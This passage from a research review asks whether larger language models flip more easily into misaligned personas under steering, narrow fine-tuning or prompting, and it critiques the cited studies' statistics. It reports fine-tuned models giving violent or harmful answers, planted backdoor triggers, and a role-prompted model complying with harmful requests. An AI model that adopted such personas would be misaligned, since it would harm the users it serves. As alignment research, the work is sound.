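None of these studies compares the sharpness of a persona direction across model sizes in a way that could test the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues analysed the features of one model. Vetter and colleagues used four models, but no two were different sizes of the same generation. Costa and Vicente looked at persona activations only in Qwen3-235B.

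Drake and Eberstadt come closest to answering this question. They measured the persona slope on insecure code in two sizes of Qwen2.5. It was −0.52 in the 32-billion-parameter model and +0.024 in the 7-billion-parameter model, where a random direction gives a similar slope. Low-rank training on insecure code also flipped the larger model more. This seems to fit the hypothesis, with the persona becoming more useful to training as models grow.

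But the slope measures how much the direction helps the model fit a dataset, not separability or concentration. Drake and Eberstadt also warn that the two numbers have no common unit, because the activation spaces have 3,584 and 5,120 dimensions. And the two directions seem to come from different flips, insecure code in the larger model and medical advice in the smaller one. Those personas overlap only slightly even within the 32-billion-parameter model, so the slope at 7 billion may be flat because Drake and Eberstadt tested the wrong persona for the data.

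They report separability only for the 32-billion-parameter model. A classifier could distinguish the misaligned persona in the base model's activations with an AUC of about 0.89, meaning it would rank a random misaligned example above a random aligned one about 89% of the time. For two bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations, slightly less than for the blunt concept in the toy model. Evidently, a model can flip through a direction that wasn't especially sharp before fine-tuning. Without the same measurement for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, we can't tell whether 0.89 is high or low for a model of this size.

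## Does the same push along a direction move a larger model further?

Steering directly measures how much a representation affects a model's behavior, because researchers change the activations themselves without retraining the model. If sharper concepts are easier to flip, the effect should appear even within a single model.

### Sharper and blunter concepts in the same model

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, as Braun found, steering works more reliably for behaviours whose pairs of examples differ in similar directions. This property, directional agreement, has an exact definition. Each pair contains one example that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and subtracting their activations gives a difference $d_i$. The steering vector $v$ is the average of the differences, and directional agreement is the average cosine between them and that vector:

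$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(d_i, v)$$

It is 1 if every pair differs in exactly the same direction, and close to 0 if the differences have little in common.

Comparing this number between models of different widths would be risky. In the toy model, a concept with $m = 3$ has an agreement of about 0.066 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.033 in 16,384, although it is equally separable in both. The effect is less extreme in real activations, because paired examples share most of their text and therefore much of their noise. Even so, a low score in a wide model may be partly due to its width.

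Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used a different measure, linear accessibility, in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A model's output layer normally converts the last layer's activation into a score for every possible next token. Billa used the logit lens, which applies the output layer to the activations of earlier layers instead. Linear accessibility at a layer is the share of prompts for which the correct token gets the highest score there.

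Billa tested 25 concepts with two one-word answers each, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood. To steer toward one answer, Billa took prompts where the other answer was correct, added the difference between the two answers' mean activations, and recorded how much the probability of the target word rose. Steering worked better for concepts with higher peak accessibility, with a rank correlation between 0.86 and 0.91 depending on the model.

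Many of the concepts had almost no accessibility and almost no steering effect, which raises the correlation. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three of the models but only about 0.5 in the other two. One large exception was the concept of even and odd numbers in Gemma-2-2B. It had an accessibility of 0.27, but steering raised the probability of the target word by less than one percentage point.

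Some of the correlation also arises because the measure and the outcome overlap. Accessibility measures whether the output layer would produce the right word from an activation, and the steering effect is a change in the probability of that word. It's also unclear how to apply the measure to a persona, which isn't a word. The pair "dangerous" and "safe" had an accessibility of zero in Gemma-2-2B and barely responded to steering. Yet Wollschläger and colleagues found directions that control refusal in the chat version of the same model, so a concept can influence behaviour without being accessible as a word.

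Billa also trained ordinary linear probes on Gemma-2-2B, which were more than 93% accurate at every layer, even the early ones where steering did nothing. This is weak evidence that answers can be separable at a layer where steering fails, because the probes appear to have separated one target answer from all the others, and always guessing "other" would have been right 88% to 99% of the time. For refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by contrast, the steering effect rose almost in step with separability along the refusal direction over the eight layers that Billa steered (a correlation of 0.945), though both also rise with depth.

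At a fixed model size, concepts with sharper representations tend to steer better. But this evidence comes from comparing different concepts or different layers, which also differ in other ways. The compression test by Teo and colleagues comes closest to changing the sharpness of a single concept, but compression also changed much else in the model.

### More accessible concepts, but no steady gain in steering

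Billa also compared five sizes of EleutherAI's Pythia models, all trained on the same text. The table gives averages over 23 concepts. The effect is the rise in the target word's probability, in percentage points.

| Parameters | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts with accessibility above 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average accessibility | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
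| Average steering effect | 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The claim that larger models have more steerable concepts is based on the first row, where the number of such concepts rises from 5 to 9 and levels off at 2.8 billion parameters. "Steerable" here means only that accessibility exceeded 0.1, so the row shows the expected effect of steering. The measured effect, in the last row, more than tripled from the smallest model to the largest. The whole gain came between 160 and 410 million parameters, and the effect did not improve over the next 17-fold increase in size.

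A measure that predicts which concepts steer best within a model may not predict which model steers best. Within the largest Pythia model, the rank correlation between accessibility and steering effect was 0.86 across concepts. Across the five models, the rank correlation between average accessibility and average steering effect is only 0.4, and without the smallest model it is −0.2. Five models can't establish much, and the averages include many concepts that hardly responded to steering. Still, the larger models didn't move further, even though each push covered the full gap between the concept's two average activations, which favours a sharper concept in the toy model.

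The rise in accessibility may also be due less to geometry than to larger Pythia models answering more of the questions correctly. In five sets of questions that Billa tried on Gemma-2-2B, accessibility was 0.47 to 0.95 on the prompts the model answered correctly and 0 to 0.17 on those it got wrong.

### The best setting for each model

The results that most favour the idea that larger models are easier to steer come from Google's Gemma models. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePS, which learns a steering vector through training instead of computing it by subtracting averages. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes answers containing a concept more likely, and erasing its direction makes ordinary answers more likely.

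The concepts were mostly topics, such as online gambling, which the model had to work into its answers to unrelated questions. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Wu and colleagues combined the scores with a harmonic mean, so a failure on any one sharply lowers the result. For each concept, they chose the push strength that scored best on five instructions and tested it on five others.

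The table shows results for RePS vectors and for prompts that asked for the same concepts. The two Gemma 2 models have two scores each, one for each of two layers with different concept lists.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a concept by steering | 0.76, 0.61 | 0.89, 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Adding a concept by prompting | 0.70, 0.73 | 1.08, 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
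| Suppressing a concept by steering | 1.21, 0.93 | 1.10, 0.83 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

Steering scores rise with model size in the first row, and Wu and colleagues conclude that their vectors scale with the model. However, the largest increase is between 9 and 12 billion parameters, where the model generation, concepts and training data also change, and the maximum answer length grows from 128 to 768 tokens. Less changes between 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the score rises by only 0.04, while repeated runs with identical settings differed by up to 0.05.

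Prompting scores rose as well. Steering scored 83% as high as prompting in the 12-billion-parameter model and 82% as high in the 27-billion-parameter one, so the improvement could come from larger models writing better answers under any kind of control. But in the third row, the prompts encouraged the model to bring up the concept, and the test applied the same vectors in reverse to keep it out. This worked slightly worse in the larger models.

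The trend also depends on the method. From the 2-billion- to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the plain difference in means barely changed, going from 0.30 and 0.18 to 0.32 and 0.16, while rank-four LoRA adapters trained with RePS fell from about 0.80 to 0.63.

A direction can also fail because the method for finding it was too weak. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, trained nonlinear classifiers to detect a concept and extracted the directions in activation space that most affected the classifiers' output. They added such a direction at every layer and steered concepts that contrastive methods couldn't. If a difference in means steers a small model but not a large one, the large model may still have a usable direction that this method didn't find.

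Beaglehole and colleagues also report a comparison that bears on separability. On a benchmark of truthful and untruthful text, their detector outperformed a GPT-4o judge when it used activations from Llama-3.3-70B, but not from Llama-3.1-8B. For steering, though, they set the strength separately for each concept and model, so successful steering shows that some strength works, but not how large a push the model needed.

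### Refusal in Llama 2

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, a short workshop paper on the chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, provides the clearest evidence to the contrary. The models chose between two answers to a dangerous request, one that refused and one that complied. The researchers built a steering vector from the differences between such pairs of answers and scaled it to their average length. They then added or subtracted it at each layer in turn and recorded how much the probability of the refusing answer changed.

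The largest effect fell with model size, and they summarised this with a curve,

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x},$$

where $y$ is the peak effect and $x$ the number of parameters. They don't give the unit of $x$, but it must be billions, because in millions or single parameters the curve would be flat for all three models. In billions, it gives a change in probability of about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion.

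The curve isn't a useful scaling law because it has three adjustable constants and the study has only three models. It would fit almost any three points that fall and then level off. Just outside the range of the data, for a model with one billion parameters, it also predicts a change in probability of 1.66, when the maximum is 1.

The remaining drop is between 7 and 13 billion parameters, with almost no further change in the largest model, even though it has more than five times as many parameters as the middle one. When Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction from these models, the main drop was also between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Llama 2 7B may just be unusually easy to push.

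The researchers suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more layers of computation follow the point where it is added. The best layer for adding it was about 40% of the way through the model at every size, which leaves about 19 later layers in the 7-billion-parameter model and 48 in the largest. But within each model, the effect peaked well before the last layer, whereas it should have kept growing toward the end if later layers mainly weakened the vector. Later layers seem to be needed to turn the push into a different answer.

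At all three sizes, pushes away from refusal worked better than pushes towards it. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which they say has already moved the chat models close to the refusing end and left more room in the other direction. A model that already picks the refusing answer 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points from a push towards refusal but can lose up to 95 from a push away. This makes the sizes harder to compare, because a change in probability depends on where each model starts as well as on how far the push moves it. A larger model that starts with a wider margin could shift just as far along the direction and change its answers less.

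### Models that recover from steering

A large model may also respond to the push at first and then recover. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain ordinary things while steering them with an unrelated SAE feature. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, announced that it had made a mistake, and started again with a proper explanation, though the steering continued throughout. (The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.)

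A recovery counted only when a model explicitly started over and its last attempt was better than its first. This happened in 3.8% of nearly 4,900 answers from Llama-3.3-70B, and in fewer than 1% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and from Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

For each feature, McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the strength of the push until the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100, so the models started from roughly equal damage. Any difference in recovery therefore can't come from one model getting a weaker push. However, the experiment can't show whether the larger model needed a stronger push to go wrong.

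They don't attribute the difference to size, since the models also differ in architecture and training. The choice of layer may have contributed too. They steered Llama-3.3-70B at a layer 41% of the way through the network and the three smallest models at about 60%, which left the large model more layers to correct itself. They chose the layer for Llama-3.3-70B and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model after seeing where recovery was clearest or most frequent.

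Further experiments suggest that the model mostly detects the problem from its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered Llama-3.3-70B continue the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. The steered model restarted on comparable prompts only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of its restarts succeeded. So steering interferes with recovery, and the model can restart without detecting the vector in its activations.

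It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Steered text scored 54.5 for relevance when it followed a natural self-correction and 8.7 when nothing came before it. When it followed an inserted on-topic passage of the same length, it scored 30.4. Having relevant text to continue from therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might account for the rest, or some internal process might counteract the push. Turning off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while turning off comparable random features did not lower it.

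This probably wouldn't protect a model against a flip. A malicious answer can still address the question, unlike an answer about body positions to a question about probability. McKenzie and colleagues left out abstract features because models have trouble recognising such steering as abnormal. Their example of an abstract feature concerns how the assistant should turn down a request, so features for personas and refusal are likely to be abstract too. The study also didn't test steering towards harmful content.

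### Why the results disagree

These experiments measured different things, as the table shows.

| Models | Size of the push | Behaviour | As models grow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | The whole gap between averages | One-word answers | Effect rises at first, then shows no trend | Billa |
| Gemma 2 and 3, 2B to 27B | Best strength found for each concept | Topics in longer answers | Scores rise, as they do for prompting | Wu and colleagues |
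| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Average length of the paired differences | Choice between refusing and complying | Effect falls, mostly before 13B | *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* |
| Llama 3 and Gemma 2, 2B to 70B | Strength that does equal initial damage | Drift to unrelated topics | Only the 70B model often recovers | McKenzie and colleagues |

The Gemma experiments show how much the answer can depend on how the push is measured. The learned vectors were 20 to 30 units long, and Wu and colleagues chose a range of strengths so that the total push would roughly match the typical length of an activation. They tested strengths from 2 to 50 for Gemma 2, but needed 20 to 400 for Gemma 3. A strength of 20 is therefore an ordinary push for the older models and the weakest one tested for the newer ones. Had they used 20 everywhere, the larger models could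 well have looked almost unaffected. Setting the push to a fixed share of activation length makes it comparable across models, and when the best strength is used for each concept, steering works better on the larger models.

The same problem could explain some of the fall in Llama 2. The researchers based the vector's length on the differences between examples and didn't report how long the activations were. If activations grow faster with model size than those differences do, the vector was smaller relative to the activations in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the smaller models.

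The score at the best strength reflects both leverage and how hard one can push before the text becomes incoherent. A larger model might tolerate a stronger push and so reach a higher score, even if each unit of push moves it no further. That higher score is what matters to someone who wants to control a model. But the hypothesis is about small changes having large effects, and a best-strength score can't distinguish a model that flips after a small push from one that needs a large push but keeps writing fluently.

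The choice of concept matters because words, topics and refusal may not change with model size in the same way. The Llama 2 experiment tested only refusal, which the Pythia experiment didn't include. Vetter and colleagues compared features for personas, another kind of concept, but their comparison mixed model families and generations.

The best layer to steer depends on the behaviour. Steering changes one-word answers in Gemma-2-2B only in roughly the last quarter of the layers, while it affects refusal in Llama 2 most at about 40% of the depth. Billa tried to make Gemma-2-2B place London landmarks in Paris. The vector had no effect at the middle layer, a common default, but when applied nine layers later, it made the model place Big Ben in the heart of Paris.

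## Do larger models flip more after the same fine-tuning?

The result of a steering experiment depends on how one measures steering strength. Fine-tuning experiments avoid part of that problem because researchers can train every model on the same examples. They also test the claim about size most directly, since emergent misalignment comes from fine-tuning.

### From 4 to 671 billion parameters

Schreiber and Goldstein compared GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 168 times as many parameters as the smallest. They fine-tuned one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated this with a different random seed. To measure alignment, they gave the models 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had another language model score each completion from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed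 that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

Training on any code can lower alignment a little, so a model counted as flipped only if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the version trained on secure code. The table shows this gap in points, with an asterisk where it is statistically significant.

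| Model | Parameters, in billions | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
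| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07 | no data |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

The only two open models that flipped with both seeds have more than 200 billion parameters. GPT-4o flipped too, with a gap of 2.38. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, so Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200 billion. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the gap was 0.67.

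A few very large models produce most of that correlation. Among the nine models below 200 billion parameters, the average gaps in the table correlate with the logarithm of size at only about 0.3, which could easily happen by chance. The same calculation for all 13 models gives about 0.75, so the published 0.67 may rest on slightly different data. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the result could be due mainly to DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or to differences between model families.

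Models of equal size also differ a great deal, and post-training did not shift the gap in a consistent direction. The chat model DeepSeek-V3.1 had twice the average gap of its base model. In the Llama 70B pair, the base model had an average gap of 1.5 and the chat model had none. The base model also flipped more in the Qwen3-30B pair.

Which model is "larger" also depends on the measure. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, about 37 billion in DeepSeek-V3.1 and 22 billion in Qwen3-235B. The Llama models use all 70 billion of theirs. They also have the widest activations, with a hidden dimension of 8,192, compared with 7,168 in DeepSeek-V3.1 and 4,096 in Qwen3-235B. If a wider activation space made concepts sharper and flips easier, as Teo and colleagues' account implies, the Llama models should have flipped most.

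Schreiber and Goldstein then fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. The correlation with size rose to 0.90, but every model flipped, including the smallest, so 200 billion parameters is not a general threshold for flipping. Many of the test sentences concern safety and harm, which are directly related to bad medical advice, so some of the measured misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself rather than a broad flip.

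### How far and how soon

These correlations describe how misaligned a model is at the end of training, but the hypothesis is about how small an update is enough to flip it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training, which gives a rough answer.

With insecure code, the larger chat models seem to flip sooner. The last checkpoint without a significant gap was at step 8 of about 40 in both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, and at steps 12 and 24 in the Qwen3-235B runs. In the three models that flipped with only one seed, it was between steps 28 and 36. But a model that ends up with a large gap will reach statistical significance earlier, even if all the models start to change at the same step.

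With medical advice, when the models flipped had no visible relation to their size. The last aligned copy came from step 3 for both the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and DeepSeek-V3.1, and from between steps 1 and 4 for the others, except DeepSeek's base model, which had no aligned copy. So the larger models ended up further from where they started, but they didn't take less training to flip. Steps are only roughly comparable between models because the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, differed.

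### The concentration explanation

Schreiber and Goldstein base their link between sharpness and flipping on a different correlation, between a model's alignment before fine-tuning and the change in its alignment after training on insecure code. This correlation was −0.60, with or without controlling for model size.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's account, better-aligned models lose the most alignment because their good conduct is more concentrated in a single direction, so training that disturbs that direction damages honesty, restraint and concern for people together. They infer this from Giordani's report of a shared alignment direction, and didn't measure how concentrated alignment was in any of their 13 models.

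The correlation needs no such mechanism. To calculate a model's loss of alignment, one subtracts its starting score $a$ from its final score $b$, so $a$ is on both sides of the comparison. Suppose the starting and final scores had nothing to do with each other and were equally spread out. Then

$$\text{corr}(a,\; b - a) = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.71,$$

which is stronger than the −0.60 they found. High scores have further to fall, and some are high partly by luck.

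The gap between the insecure and secure versions avoids this problem because both versions start from the same model. Schreiber and Goldstein report in an appendix that starting alignment didn't predict this gap (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). They conclude that well-aligned models may lose more alignment from any fine-tuning, with insecure code adding a roughly constant amount of harm.

The concentration account wouldn't explain the trend with size even if it were right. Schreiber and Goldstein treat size and starting alignment as independent predictors, and their explanation concerns only starting alignment. Concentration could produce the size trend only if alignment were more concentrated in larger models. The closest measurements are of refusal, where Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger Qwen models supported more refusal directions.

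### Eight models without a trend

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment after fine-tuning. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 items testing eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets. They excluded test items from the same domain as the training data, so that a model trained on bad code wouldn't be scored as misaligned just for writing more bad code.

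The score is the increase in a model's misbehaviour rate after fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. A model that misbehaves 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% after has risen 40 points out of a possible 80, so it scores 0.5. The table gives the average score over all behaviours and datasets, along with the drop in the share of coherent answers.

| Model | Parameters, in billions | Score | Drop in coherent answers, in points |
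|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 | 26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 | 14.2 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 | 11.1 |

The correlation between the score and the logarithm of size is about −0.15. Both extreme results are doubtful. Ministral-3-14B lost nearly 7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed in any respect, and Domingues and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning didn't reach enough of it. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention to combine information from different tokens, and the LoRA adapters didn't modify the mechanism that the other 48 use instead. But the adapters did modify another part of every layer, and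 their training converged normally, so this explanation is plausible but not certain. Without Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation is about −0.06, which is still no trend.

Each score also comes from a single seed per dataset. The published error ranges cover only the choice of test items, and changing the seed was enough to make Llama-3.1-70B flip in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. Small differences between models, such as Qwen3-8B scoring slightly higher than Qwen3-32B, shouldn't be taken as evidence of a reverse trend.

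### Why the two studies can both be right

The largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion parameters, while the consistent flips from insecure code occurred in models with more than 200 billion. The studies mostly agree within the size range they share. EMERGE's eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 after fine-tuning on insecure code, measured on the eight questions from the original study of emergent misalignment, and none of the smaller models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested flipped with both seeds.

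The choice of data probably matters more than the difference in benchmarks. Domingues and colleagues also gave their models the original eight questions, and the models' ranking was almost the same as on EMERGE (a rank correlation of 0.88). But Llama-3.3-70B, which had the second-highest score over the 13 datasets, didn't flip when fine-tuned on insecure code alone.

Other work on smaller models has produced mixed results. *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) compared models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of −0.63 between size and misalignment in that study, meaning larger models were less misaligned, though it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). They consider this compatible with a threshold above 200 billion parameters, since misalignment was rare at every size Dickson tested.

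Schreiber and Goldstein also report that Chua and colleagues (2025) found the opposite within one model family in *Thought Crime*. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for Qwen3-8B. Training on insecure code didn't misalign Qwen3-32B at all in Chua's experiments. But in EMERGE, Qwen3-32B scored 0.197 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.236. The ranking of two models from the same family can therefore change with the data, the training settings and the test, so a size trend from one dataset may not apply to others.

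Small models can flip. Domingues and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues (2025), who ran the rank-one experiment mentioned earlier, produced emergent misalignment across model families and sizes. Turner and colleagues also built datasets of narrow bad advice, such as risky financial tips, because insecure code tended to leave models incoherent as well as misaligned. So a model that doesn't flip after training on insecure code may be poorly matched to the data rather than resistant to misalignment.

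### Training in the other direction

If larger models are easy to push towards bad behaviour because their concepts are sharp, they should also be easy to push towards good behaviour. Canale (2026) tested this in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a pilot study of seven Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and registered the analysis before running it.

One part tested for risky dispositions by having the models choose between two answers to questions on topics such as seeking power or wealth and accepting correction. Before fine-tuning, they picked the risky answer 37% to 48% of the time. Canale then fine-tuned each model on the safe answers, with the same LoRA settings at every size, and counted how many examples it took to bring risky answers down to 5% without a loss of general knowledge.

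The computing power this required grew as $N^{0.48}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Processing one example takes computing power in proportion to $N$, so the number of examples is

$$\frac{N^{0.48}}{N} = N^{-0.52}.$$

A model ten times larger needs three times as much computing power but only 30% as many examples. On the fitted curve, the largest model needs 11 times as much computing power as the smallest and about one-thirteenth as many examples. Larger models are therefore easier to change when measured by the number of examples, but harder when measured by computing power. The number of examples is closer to the "small update" in the hypothesis, although neither measure shows how far the weights moved.

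This partly fits the hypothesis, but the advantage seems to fade as models grow. When Canale fitted only the models with at least 3 billion parameters, the exponent for computing power rose to 0.71, where 1 would mean that a larger model needs just as many examples as a smaller one. An exploratory fit put the exponent at 0.99 around 72 billion parameters, with a wide margin of error. A repeat on Qwen3 gave 0.30, but 0.85 without the smallest model. So larger models gained most of their advantage at the small end of the range, far below the sizes at which insecure code produced consistent flips.

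The training also fell short of a full flip in reverse, because the models had no assistant training to restore and the test questions resembled the training questions. It did have some effect beyond its target. Training to reduce risky dispositions also lowered the rate of false answers in a separate test by an average of 14 points, and training on truthful answers lowered risky dispositions by an average of 16 points. This looks like a mild counterpart of emergent misalignment, with narrow good data improving behaviour elsewhere. Canale averages these figures over all model sizes, so they don't show whether good behaviour spreads further in larger models.

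Not every behaviour was easier to change in larger models, either. Canale planted a backdoor in chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so that they gave a hostile reply whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. When the corrective training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. If larger models learned everything from fewer examples, this number should also have fallen as model size increased.

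### Other reasons for a trend with size

None of these studies measured how sharply the models represented safety concepts before fine-tuning. A correlation between size and flipping therefore fits the sharpness hypothesis no better than several other explanations.

Larger models may flip more because they learn the training data better. Zhang and colleagues found that the lower a model's loss on narrow harmful data, the more broadly misaligned it usually became. Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't produce runs that learned the data equally well but stayed much better aligned. They worked mainly with 32-billion-parameter models and didn't compare sizes. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) compared sizes and found that larger models on average picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster, although the trend was probably reversed in Gemma 2.

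But better learning must involve more than skill. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs that flipped, the models had acquired on average 93% of their final skill at writing insecure code before any significant misalignment appeared. The loss may keep falling after the skill levels off, for instance because the model becomes more confident in its answers. Comparing models of different sizes at the same loss would separate an explanation based on better learning from one based on sharpness, provided that the loss meant the same thing at each size.

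Training settings are another possible cause. Schreiber and Goldstein chose each model's learning rate with a standard rule. When they cut GPT-4o's rate to 3% of the default, its gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept nearly all of its skill at the task. That drop is larger than the average gap of any open model below 200 billion parameters, so a rule that set the rate slightly too high for large models could have produced the whole trend.

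Domingues and colleagues used one learning rate for every model, which isn't neutral either. The two models with the lowest scores also lost almost no coherence, as one would expect if fine-tuning at that rate was much weaker for them. A similar problem appears in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which tested a defence against misalignment. Settings tuned on a 120-billion-parameter model worked for that model, but not consistently for models with 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family.

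Comparisons across model sizes are also hard to interpret because most keep the adapter's rank fixed, and rank affected how far insecure code misaligned Qwen2.5-32B in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments. In Canale's study, the fixed rank meant that the adapter held just under 2% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 0.3% in the largest. This might restrict larger models more and make them fall back on an existing persona, but only if the adapter's capacity relative to the model matters, rather than just its absolute rank.

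Larger models may also respond more strongly to cues in their context. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports that the same training on a model's own outputs increased compliance with harmful requests more in larger Qwen3 models, across sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to the larger models' better use of context, which strengthened the training signal. The smallest models also complied more often before training, so their compliance had less room to rise. Compliance isn't a flip in the sense used here, but the proposed cause resembles the LessWrong post's other suggestion, that larger models are better at detecting what the training data imply.

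## Can a prompt move a larger model out of its assistant persona more easily?

If larger models respond more strongly to cues in their context, a prompt alone should move them further from the assistant persona. A model computes each token's activations partly from the tokens before it, so an instruction to play a pirate shifts the activations of later tokens for as long as it stays in the conversation. Fine-tuning builds a similar shift into the weights, so that shift also affects conversations that never mention pirates.

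*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a mathematical form to the idea that prompting and steering update the same belief about the active persona. Examples in the prompt supply evidence for a persona, while steering changes how probable it was to begin with. In a simplified version, the odds of a malicious persona $M$ against the assistant $A$ after $n$ examples are

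$$\frac{P(M)}{P(A)} \times \ell^{\,n},$$

where $\ell$ is how many times likelier $M$ is than $A$ to produce each example. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000. If $\ell$ is 2, ten examples make the odds about even, and if $\ell$ is 10, three are enough. A model that distinguishes the two characters more sharply would therefore flip after fewer examples. But so would a model that simply makes better use of its context.

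### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the personas of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. The model answered 240 questions as each character under five instructions, and another language model checked whether the answers took on the role. For each character with enough answers that did, they averaged the model's middle-layer activations over those answers.

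The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation as the ordinary assistant minus its average activation across the characters it fully played. The axis is close to the direction along which the characters vary most, and the ordinary assistant is almost at one end of that direction.

Much of this structure seems to come from pre-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the same answers through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, the main direction had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the chat model's. The base model only processed text that the chat model had written, though, so this shows that it can distinguish the characters but not whether it would play them as the chat model does.

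### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in longer conversations of up to 15 turns. All three tested models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The model's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on gradual drift. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. In one conversation, a prompt told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it complied with harmful requests. A series of ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back to the assistant range without any training, and it refused the next harmful request about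 half the time.

A model can move away from the assistant end of the axis without flipping. Lu and colleagues put the models into various roles and then asked harmful questions. A model's position on the axis correlated with its rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which leaves at least 73% of the variation unexplained. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but models give more harmful answers as the demon. A direction such as GPT-4o's toxic persona feature may therefore measure a flip better than distance from the assistant does.

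### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues also tried to hold models near the assistant end. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is a minimum position, they replaced each activation $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

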